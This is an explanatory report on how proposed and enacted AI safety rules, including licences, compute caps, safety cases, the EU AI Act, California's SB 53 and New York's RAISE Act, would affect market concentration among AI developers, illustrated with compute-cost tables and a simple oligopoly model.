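# How licensing, compute caps and safety cases for powerful AI tools affect market concentration

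## Proposed controls on powerful AI and the market they would enter

Researchers and campaign groups have proposed licences, compute caps and safety cases as controls on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Under a licensing rule, developers need official permission to train, release or run any system the rule covers. A compute cap is a limit on computing power that nobody may exceed, even with a licence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

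People who propose such controls generally want AI to stay a tool. "Tool AI" here means AI that extends what people can do but lacks at least one of high autonomy, high generality and high capability, so that people stay in control of it. A common objection is that safety rules might leave a few corporations or state-backed projects in charge of the best tools, because large companies can afford auditors, lawyers and delays and small ones often cannot. Whether the objection is right depends on what the rules require and what the market would look like without them.

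Economists call a market concentrated when a few firms hold most of it. A common measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among five firms scores 2,000. Firms already in the market when a rule takes effect are incumbents. A barrier to entry is a cost or restriction on newcomers that protects incumbents from their competition.

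Most of the proposals regulate through "compute", the computation used to train or run a model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. Total compute is measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation, and the rate of computation is measured in FLOP per second. Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^27 FLOP is a hundred times 10^25. A threshold is the level of compute, revenue, spending or capability above which a rule applies. The thresholds are mostly meant for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

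### Five tiers and two caps

The most detailed plan for a world of AI tools comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above top human level. He wants companies to build powerful systems that do not combine all three.

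The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* give working definitions of strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or could easily be made to do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify. A model has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

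The tier then depends on how many of the three properties a system is strong in. A system weak in all three (RT-0) needs no permission. A system strong in one (RT-1) needs no permission for training but may need a safety case before release, depending on risk and use. If a system is strong in two (RT-2), the developer must register the training run with a national authority. Release then requires independent audits and a safety case showing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level, and the authorities must approve these everywhere people can use the model. A system strong in all three (RT-3) needs official approval of a safety and security plan before training starts. Its safety case must guarantee that the risk stays below the authorised level, and the system must have, among other things, a killswitch that nobody can remove. RT-4 covers models above the compute caps and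 forbids training or releasing them until an international agreement lifts the cap.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, would be almost unregulated. It performs at expert level but is narrow and passive, so nobody would need permission to train it. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, falls in the same tier because the definitions treat it as general but neither autonomous nor expert-level. OpenAI's later model o3 counts as expert-level and is hardly less general than GPT-4, so it belongs in RT-2. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, also belongs in RT-2 because it is listed as an example of both generality and intelligence. Its makers would need audits and an approved safety case to release it, an odd result that shows counting strong properties is a coarse way to measure danger.

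One tier of Tool AI would therefore still face substantial regulation. A system that answers expert questions in every field and waits for instructions is clearly a tool, and is probably what many customers want most, but it would need registration, audits and approval in each country. The leading models of 2026 may fall into a higher tier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that closed models can handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, and a system counts as strongly autonomous if someone could easily get it to do many-step work. Developers of models in that tier would have to remove the autonomy or face the rules for AGI.

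Passivity and killswitch requirements are harder to meet with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer who publishes the weights cannot promise that a passive model will stay passive, and it is unclear how a killswitch could be made impossible to remove from such a model.

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output and 10^20 FLOP per second on the rate at which a model runs. Governments could adjust both. Unlike the tiers, the caps take no account of the three properties, so a narrow tool above either cap would be as illegal as an AGI. Below the caps, developers would report every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. A tiered system would grant licences based on safety cases and audits, and the most dangerous combinations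 of the three properties would carry strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

How FLOP are counted affects competition. Under the accounting rules in the Keep the Future Human appendixes, the count for a distilled model, one that learns from the outputs of a larger model, includes the larger model's training compute. Discarded trial models do not count. A small firm that distills a leader's model must therefore count the leader's training compute, while the leader can leave out its own failed experiments.

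Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap of 10^27. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so unless the trend broke, a developer has probably already passed the cap without publishing the figure. In that case, the cap would forbid some models now on sale as well as future ones.

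### A licensing agency and a draft treaty

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is an American plan from a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, AI beyond human ability in general. Congress would turn the federal AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator, possibly with fees from the regulated firms as its income. The agency would issue three kinds of licence:

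- A training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would have to present plans for reducing risk and for shutting the system down.
- A compute licence for cloud companies and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second. Holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An application licence for anyone who builds on a licensed model. Applicants would declare the purpose and the sector, and approval would be automatic where an application closely resembles one already licensed.

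Some prohibitions apply at any size. AI may not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, and it may not improve or develop other AI systems. It may not escape its designated environment or reach outside networks where the regulator considers the scope unsafe, "even with authorisation". (A further ban evidently targets systems without a robust safety case, though the published sentence has the condition the wrong way round.)

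A small developer that trains a narrow medical model from scratch with 10^23 FLOP needs no licence from ControlAI's agency. But a three-person company selling a contract-checking tool that runs on someone else's licensed model has to apply, even though it will never come near 10^25 FLOP. Automatic approval would help later companies of this kind more than the first.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a halt that could last decades, and their plan treats tools mainly as something to preserve during that time. Their draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval, are monitored and may use only techniques from an official list. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without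 approval. The treaty also restricts research that would make AI more capable, since developers could otherwise use better algorithms to get around the compute limit.

The proposal would also require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a yardstick for AI hardware. Existing models would stay in use, and there would be exceptions for safe, narrow AI such as self-driving cars. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, and each would have a veto.

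Written as powers of ten, these thresholds look closer together than they are. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars with a simple formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They take a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, assume that the main phase of training uses 15 to 35 per cent of that, and price each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.00. The table uses those figures for the training thresholds. For the hardware thresholds, it uses Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. Newer chips do the same work for less, so the dollar figures are probably high by now.

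| Threshold | What the proposal does there | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring begin | $12,000–56,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues: training ban | $1.2–5.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | ControlAI: training licence; Aguirre: reporting | $12–56 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre: training cap | $1.2–5.6 billion |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Scher and colleagues: monitored facilities only above this | $0.5 million |
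| 10^17 FLOP per second | ControlAI: compute licence | 100 H100s, $3 million |
| 10^18 FLOP per second | Aguirre: reporting | 1,000 H100s, $32 million |
| 10^20 FLOP per second | Aguirre: cap on running a model | 100,000 H100s, $3.2 billion |

So the plans can treat the same product very differently. Developers could train a protein-structure model that needs less than 10^22 FLOP without permission under any of the plans, and only Aguirre's might require a safety case before release. If a newcomer trained a general assistant from scratch with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, ControlAI's agency would not require a training licence. Aguirre's scheme would require registration, audits and an approved safety case if the assistant reached expert level. The treaty would outlaw the assistant but let established companies keep using those they had already trained.

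ControlAI's compute licence would apply from a hundred H100s, a threshold low enough to cover small cloud providers and some university clusters as well as frontier developers. Aguirre's cap on training, by contrast, would affect only the handful of organisations that could spend enough on one model to reach it.

### The frontier and its followers

That handful is roughly five companies. Epoch AI names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence lab, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (the developer of Grok, formerly xAI) as the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. All are American or have American owners. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's holdings at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the power capacity the company has disclosed. OpenAI may have had a narrow lead over DeepMind, whose holdings could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and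 SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

This order is not stable. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre in the world by November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also found that most AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI, so the five do not hold most of the world's AI chips. Very few firms, however, can commit a million chips to developing and running their own models.

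Chinese developers work on much smaller budgets. Denain and Wu found that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, about 23 times as much as Z.ai ($216 million) and 35 times as much as MiniMax ($141 million) over twelve-month periods in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

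The most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to estimates from Epoch AI's database that Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. The final run understates the cost of entry, because developers use most of their research compute on experiments, synthetic data and models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Developers must also pay researchers. In an older study of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI found that R&D staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of development cost.

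MiniMax's share is about $32 million for all of a year's final training runs. By the same formula, a single run of 10^25 FLOP costs $12–56 million. So in 2025 a second-rank developer was working at about the 10^25 threshold, which sounds like one that only frontier developers would reach. If such thresholds stay fixed, more firms will cross them each year. Epoch AI dates the first notable model above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3, to February 2025. On current trends, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

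Anthropic's accounts show how fast the cost of competing in this market has risen. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A newcomer with Anthropic's 2023 budget could pay for about four days of Anthropic's current spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. Commitments for later years are larger still. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's stock market filing, puts Anthropic's total at roughly $800 billion.

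Many developers of open-weight models follow closely behind the leaders, though. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight release's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows between releases. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier.

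Three months is probably the low end of the range. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, where developers cannot see the test data. Epoch AI's overview page, *Open-weight models*, reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, measured in October 2026, and an average of four months in general capability, measured in May. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a similar lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

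Even ten months is short for an industry with entry costs like these, and it limits what the leaders can charge for anything last year's models could do. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. An investor in the same article expected open models to handle 95 per cent of companies' queries eventually. That is one investor's guess, but it fits the ranking Mozilla reported for September 2026, in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

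AI tools are in effect sold in two markets. Customers who want the most powerful tools can choose among a few American companies, while those who accept tools some months older have a wide choice and falling prices. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. A rule could do a lot of damage in the market for older tools even if it left the market for the most powerful ones unchanged.

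### Why so few firms, with no rules at all

Economies of scale can explain this concentration without a licensing regime. Suppose a developer spends a fixed sum F to create a model, serves q customers and pays c to serve each one. The average cost per customer is F/q + c, which falls as q rises. If F is $5 billion, the amount OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, a firm with 100 million customers has to recover $50 from each to cover F. A rival with 10 million customers has to recover $500 from each or build a worse model. Economies of scale are strong in software because it has, as Keep the Future Human puts it, "near-zero marginal production cost".

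Growth in demand does not solve this problem as it might in an ordinary industry. A larger market for bread has room for more bakeries because the cost of an oven stays the same. AI developers compete on quality, which they improve by spending more on compute, so F grows with revenue. The extra money goes into bigger training runs at the same few firms.

Two things limit the leader's advantage. The first is that c is not zero. Copying a model's weights costs nothing, but each answer uses chips and electricity, so a leader with ten times the customers pays far more to run its model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts that expense at about 55 per cent of the company's $16.286 billion revenue for the first half of the year. Part of the expense will be for research, but a traditional software company has no comparable expense,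 and it leaves room for a rival that can run a decent model cheaply.

The other is that imitation costs less than discovery. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower can skip much of the search by learning the answer from publications, from rumour or by training on the leader's outputs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for such training. They also tested the idea on their spending data. A follower that skips the search should put a higher share of its research compute into final training runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share looks much like OpenAI's. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error bars. The short lag of open-weight models is better evidence that followers learn cheaply, though it cannot show how they learn.

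Easy copying therefore favours a few large firms when a leader copies its own model to serve another million users, but it favours many firms when rivals copy the leader's methods or download an open model and improve it. Regulation can do little to limit the leader's copying of its own model. It can easily restrict copying by rivals, for example by assigning a distilled model the compute total of the model it learned from, or by requiring controls that no open-weight developer can maintain.

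### What a rule adds

A market of five firms after a licensing law proves nothing against the law, because there were five before it. The right comparison is between the market with the rule and the same market, at the same date, without it:

added concentration = concentration with the rule − concentration without it

Suppose five equal firms share the market for frontier AI and a licensing rule drives one of them out. If the other four split its customers evenly, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 2,000 to 2,500. The rule is responsible for that increase unless the fifth firm would have left that year anyway, for example because it could not pay for a training run 3.5 times as expensive as the last. A compute cap might even leave the market less concentrated than it would otherwise have been, if it holds leaders in place while others catch up.

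The comparison must also specify which market it covers. A duty that begins at 10^27 FLOP can affect competition among the leading developers without affecting the makers of contract-checking tools. An application licence might do the reverse. The comparison needs dates too, because the market would change even without regulation. Frontier training gets more expensive every year while last year's capability gets cheaper, so a fixed FLOP threshold covers different firms in 2028 than it did in 2026.

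Market shares do not measure everything that worries the critics. Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or their enforcement to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. It can protect incumbents for years before the index changes. A national champion is a company that a government favours with money, contracts, permissions or protection as a matter of policy. It may owe its position more to the state than to any cost of compliance. Five equal firms also score 2,000 on the index whether they can release what they like or one ministry can block any of them. A ministry with that power is a gatekeeper, the body that decides who may use a powerful system and on what terms, and it makes control over the tools more concentrated than the index shows.

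## Compliance costs and the firms they exclude

The simplest way a safety rule can reduce the number of firms in a market is by raising their costs. Suppose a law makes every developer spend $2 million a year on evaluations, documents and reports. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $1 billion, but 20 per cent for one with $10 million, and may well be the smaller company's whole profit. The large company spreads the cost over more sales, as it does the cost of creating a model. A levy of 0.2 per cent of revenue would raise the same $2 million from the large company without putting the small one at a disadvantage.

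Small firms may also pay more for each hour of compliance work. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, gives an example from California's privacy rules, which require some businesses to assess the risks of handling personal data. The state's economists assumed 120 hours of in-house work at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. But many small businesses have nobody in-house to do the work, and at a consultant's rate of $148 an hour, the same assessment costs $17,760.

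### How many firms a market can support

Economists use a standard model to estimate how many firms a market can support when each must pay a fixed cost. In the model, n identical firms sell the same product and compete by choosing how much to sell. The price P falls in a straight line as total output Q rises, so P = a − bQ. Each firm pays c per unit sold, plus a fixed cost F to be in the market.

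A firm that sells q units earns (P − c)q − F. It picks the q that makes this as large as possible, taking its rivals' output as given, and the best choice satisfies a − c − bQ − bq = 0. Because the firms are identical, Q = nq, which gives each firm's output and its margin on each unit:

q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))

P − c = (a − c) / (n + 1)

Multiplying the two gives a firm's profit before fixed costs, (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²). If entry is free, firms keep arriving until that profit only just covers F:

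n + 1 = (a − c) / √(bF)

If every firm must also pay a compliance cost R, the fixed cost rises from F to F + R, and n + 1 is multiplied by √(F / (F + R)). This proportional change depends only on the size of R relative to F, not on market size or unit costs.

If a law costs every firm $20 million, its effect on a market that starts with nine firms depends on F. When F is $1 billion, the factor is √(1,000/1,020), or 0.990, so n + 1 falls from 10 to 9.9 and n falls to about 8.9. When F is $20 million, the factor is √(20/40), or 0.707, and n falls to about 6.1.

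Because a market cannot contain 0.9 of a firm, and the weakest firm in a real market usually has a little profit to spare, a fair reading of the first result is that the market has about a one in ten chance of losing a firm. The margin on each unit in that market rises by 1 per cent. The second market loses about three firms, its Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from about 1,110 to 1,650, and its margin on each unit rises by 41 per cent.

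The formula also shows how large a compliance cost has to be before it reduces the number of firms. R must reach 23 per cent of F to take a market from nine firms to eight, and 44 per cent to take it from five to four. A frontier developer has fixed costs in the billions, so paperwork alone would have to be extraordinarily expensive to force one out. A company that fine-tunes models for hospitals might have fixed costs of only a few million dollars, and a $1 million compliance bill could force it out of the market.

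### Delay, refusal and trust

The model leaves out some things that could matter more than the bill itself.

Delay is one compliance cost. The best open-weight model trails the best closed one by about three months, so a follower that waits three months for approval may lose much of the period in which customers would pay extra for its product. It also has to pay its staff while it waits. If the leaders wait just as long, the gap stays the same, but a first-time applicant will probably wait longer than an experienced one.

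Uncertainty about approval also acts like a larger fixed cost. Under a licensing rule, investors pay for a model before they know whether the regulator will allow it. If the chance of approval is p, a firm that is approved must earn roughly (F + R)/p to justify the investment. With F at $1 billion, R at $20 million and an 80 per cent chance of approval, the effective fixed cost is $1.275 billion and the number of firms falls from nine to about 7.9. The risk of refusal therefore reduces the number of firms by about eleven times as much as R does.

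Real firms also differ in quality, and the model can't show which of them leaves, though it is usually a weak one. If a developer with 2 per cent of the market closes, the index barely moves, but customers may have lost a company that would have challenged the leaders three years later. F also isn't fixed in AI, because the leaders keep raising it to build better models. R therefore becomes a smaller share of their costs every year, but not necessarily of other firms' costs.

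If customers trust a standard and will pay more for tools that meet it, a rises and the market supports more firms. To cancel the effect of R, a − c has to grow by a factor of √((F + R)/F). That is an increase of 1 per cent in the billion-dollar market, which seems quite achievable, but the 41 per cent increase needed in the $20 million market does not.

### Estimates for three laws

The most useful estimate for general-purpose models comes from The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted the European Union to adopt stricter rules than those under negotiation. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of meeting the European Parliament's draft requirements, the most demanding version being negotiated. It assumes that a developer adds five full-time staff for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and that every tenfold increase in compute lengthens the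 work by a third. It puts outside evaluators at $3,000 a day, and documentation and quality management at €360,000 regardless of the model's size. The table adds up these costs.

| Training compute | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

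From the top row to the bottom, investment grows 33-fold but the compliance cost grows only 1.7-fold. The cost is therefore nearly fixed, as in the model, and relative to investment it is 19 times as heavy for the smallest developer as for the largest. The Future Society calls all of these shares negligible, and the formula also gives a small effect. Even at the highest share, 1.34 per cent, a market of nine firms would shrink only to 8.9.

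These shares, however, depend on a generous measure of investment, which assumes that developers buy their chips outright and pay about €41 million in salaries, even for the smallest model. Renting chips is much cheaper. By Denain and Wu's formula, a run of 10^25 FLOP on rented chips costs $12–56 million, and the compliance cost at that size, a little over $1 million, is 2 to 9 per cent of that. A developer's real fixed costs also include staff and failed experiments, so the true share is probably between the two estimates. Even a 9 per cent share would only reduce the number of firms from nine to 8.6.

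A more serious problem is that the final law differs from the draft. Its heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which include any trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the law firm Houthoff's *AI Act*, developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and their infrastructure against cyberattack. The Future Society didn't estimate the cost of cybersecurity separately, and protecting a model's weights from a capable thief could easily cost more than all the documentation.

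Critics of the EU law often quote higher figures. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that compliance could account for up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both estimates are for AI systems, such as a product that screens job applicants, not for the general-purpose models they are built on. The 17 per cent figure dates from 2021, before the EU added duties for general-purpose models, but it is still the more relevant figure for a small company that sells a regulated application.

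The evidence is thinner for American laws. The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required outside audits. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) had several language models read that version and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, the first year would cost $108,000 to $283,000. At $395 an hour, a market rate for software contractors that Rinehart quotes elsewhere, the top of the range would still be only $1.1 million, and the bill covered companies that had spent over $100 million on training compute.

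Rinehart, who opposes the bill, takes the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law would be, but it might equally mean that the language models' estimates had little basis. New York removed the audits from the bill before it became law, so the figures are probably too high for the final Act.

There seems to be no official estimate of what developers will pay to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The California Legislature's fiscal analysis covers costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections. SB 53 makes outside audits optional, so it requires less than the bill whose costs Rinehart estimated, and $1 million a year is a reasonable upper guess for the paperwork.

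A 2024 federal proposal gives some support to that guess. The Commerce Department wanted quarterly reports from companies with very large models or computing clusters, and estimated that these would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. Three industry groups replied that this was far too low, and the head of a crypto payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Such official estimates deserve little trust in either direction. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditors that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

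All these estimates have wide margins of error, but none of the paperwork estimates for a frontier developer is much above $1 million. Actual costs would have to be twenty times higher than estimated to seriously threaten a firm with $100 million of fixed costs.

The effect of compliance costs also depends on how much of the work firms would do anyway. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the act, compares it to the state's earlier cybersecurity laws. He argues that those laws made official what responsible companies were already doing, and that New York remained a financial capital. This is a good reason to expect a low total cost, but a weaker reason to expect no effect on entry. If the leading firms already employ safety teams and publish their plans, a law that copies their practice adds almost nothing to their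 costs, while a newcomer without a safety team has to pay for all of the required work.

### Compute, revenue or spending

A law can avoid most of this by not applying to small firms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do so in two steps. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York amended its Act in March 2026 to follow California's, and the new version takes effect in January 2027. Both laws define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering topics such as intended uses and supported languages, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York or 15 days in California.

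The expensive duties begin only if the company and its affiliates also had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must then:

- write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it every year;
- summarise their risk assessments in the report on each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send New York a summary of risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months;
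- register with the state and pay a share of the running costs of the office that supervises them.

The last item could be a flat cost or a proportional one. If New York divides the office's budget equally, a developer with $600 million of revenue pays as much as Google, and its bill goes up whenever another developer leaves. If it divides the budget in proportion to revenue, neither problem arises.

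Companies that only use, host or build on other people's models have no obligations under the New York Act. This exempts the three-person company with a contract-checking tool, which would need a licence from ControlAI's agency. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found only a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP when SB 53 passed, and most of that law's requirements apply only when both thresholds are met.

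The revenue condition was a late addition in California. A committee of the California Assembly added it at $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the final law raised it to $500 million. The condition misses laboratories that can spend billions on research before they sell anything. New York's original bill would have covered them by counting spending on training compute. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, which had no revenue but could still do very large training runs.

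*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. Its sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper doesn't specify the duties of covered companies, which could range from publishing information to the continuous inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

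They argue that a threshold for training compute can miss capable models, and their first example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Many people had expected the next frontier model to be much larger than GPT-4. OpenAI instead trained o1 to reason at length before answering, so part of its ability came from the computing power it used while running. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed later that month.

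Training compute is also hard to define. Developers generate synthetic data with other models, restart runs that fail, and try techniques that turn out to be useless. A law has to specify whether each of these counts toward the total, and two states might decide differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a spending threshold would be easier to apply and need updating less often, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do.

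Some dangers have little to do with any particular model. A developer might fail to protect an important algorithm from spies, or hire someone who sabotages its systems. Similarly, a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law regulates the bank itself. Drug regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a pill seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

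For market concentration, the main advantage of a high spending threshold is that it exempts small companies whatever they build. If a leader and a start-up release models of the same size, only the leader has to comply, so the burden falls on the incumbent rather than the new entrant. In 2024, OpenAI spent five times the threshold on research compute alone, while MiniMax and Z.ai were far below it.

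The table applies the different triggers to three invented developers.

| Developer | EU duties for systemic risk | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 and RAISE as amended | $1 billion of R&D spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revenue; trains with 3 × 10^26 FLOP; spends $1.5 billion on R&D | Covered | Covered | Light duties only | Covered |
| $900 million revenue; trains with 8 × 10^25 FLOP; spends $1.2 billion on R&D | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
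| $40 million revenue; trains with 2 × 10^25 FLOP; spends $150 million on R&D | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Only the EU law reaches the third developer, which a fixed cost would hurt most. The law lets a developer above 10^25 FLOP argue that its model poses no systemic risk, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* describes, but the European Commission decides. The developer must also notify the Commission if it expects to cross the threshold, even before training ends. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules up to June 2026, adds that the EU can designate smaller models directly.

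Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections to their own plan. The first is that a company could divide its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that an attempt would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a rule for rich companies will miss models well behind the frontier if those models become able to help someone make a biological weapon. They admit they have no very good answer, and suggest spending heavily on making society more resilient.

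Exempting small developers protects competition only by leaving their models outside the rule, so the aims of safety and competition conflict. The exemption is easy to justify while dangerous abilities require huge budgets, but harder as those abilities become cheaper to develop.

Regulating how AI is used might not spare small firms either. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required every company except small businesses to produce risk plans and impact assessments if it developed, distributed or used AI in decisions that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans or services. Read literally, the bill might have covered an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Such a law moves the cost from a few developers to thousands of customers, some of whom would decide not to buy AI tools.

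### Thresholds that move by standing still

A fixed compute threshold becomes stricter for small firms every year. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an early draft, puts the cost of a training run at the threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars, and Denain and Wu's formula gives at least $120 million. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, use an estimate that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If the run cost a round $100 million at first and chip prices stayed the same, it would cost $61 million after one year and about $13.5 million after four. A compliance cost of $1 million would then have grown from 1 per cent of the cost of the run to more than 7 per cent, and much smaller companies would be paying it.

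Developers are also spending more, which brings them to the threshold sooner. Kumar and Manning assumed that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training models that developers release, and that this share would be divided among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In April 2025, there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher, with wide ranges of 103 to 306 and 45 to 148.

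They also tested a moving threshold that covers only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Small developers would never come under such a rule merely because chips had become cheaper. But the threshold depends on the largest run anywhere, and the company that did it may not have disclosed it.

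Anthropic drafted a federal safety bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In October 2026, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also pointed out that leading models now use about 100 times that much compute. "Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most start-ups never train a large model from scratch. But Sacks is right that a bill relying on compute alone would cover more firms over time. MiniMax was already working at about 10^25 FLOP in 2025.

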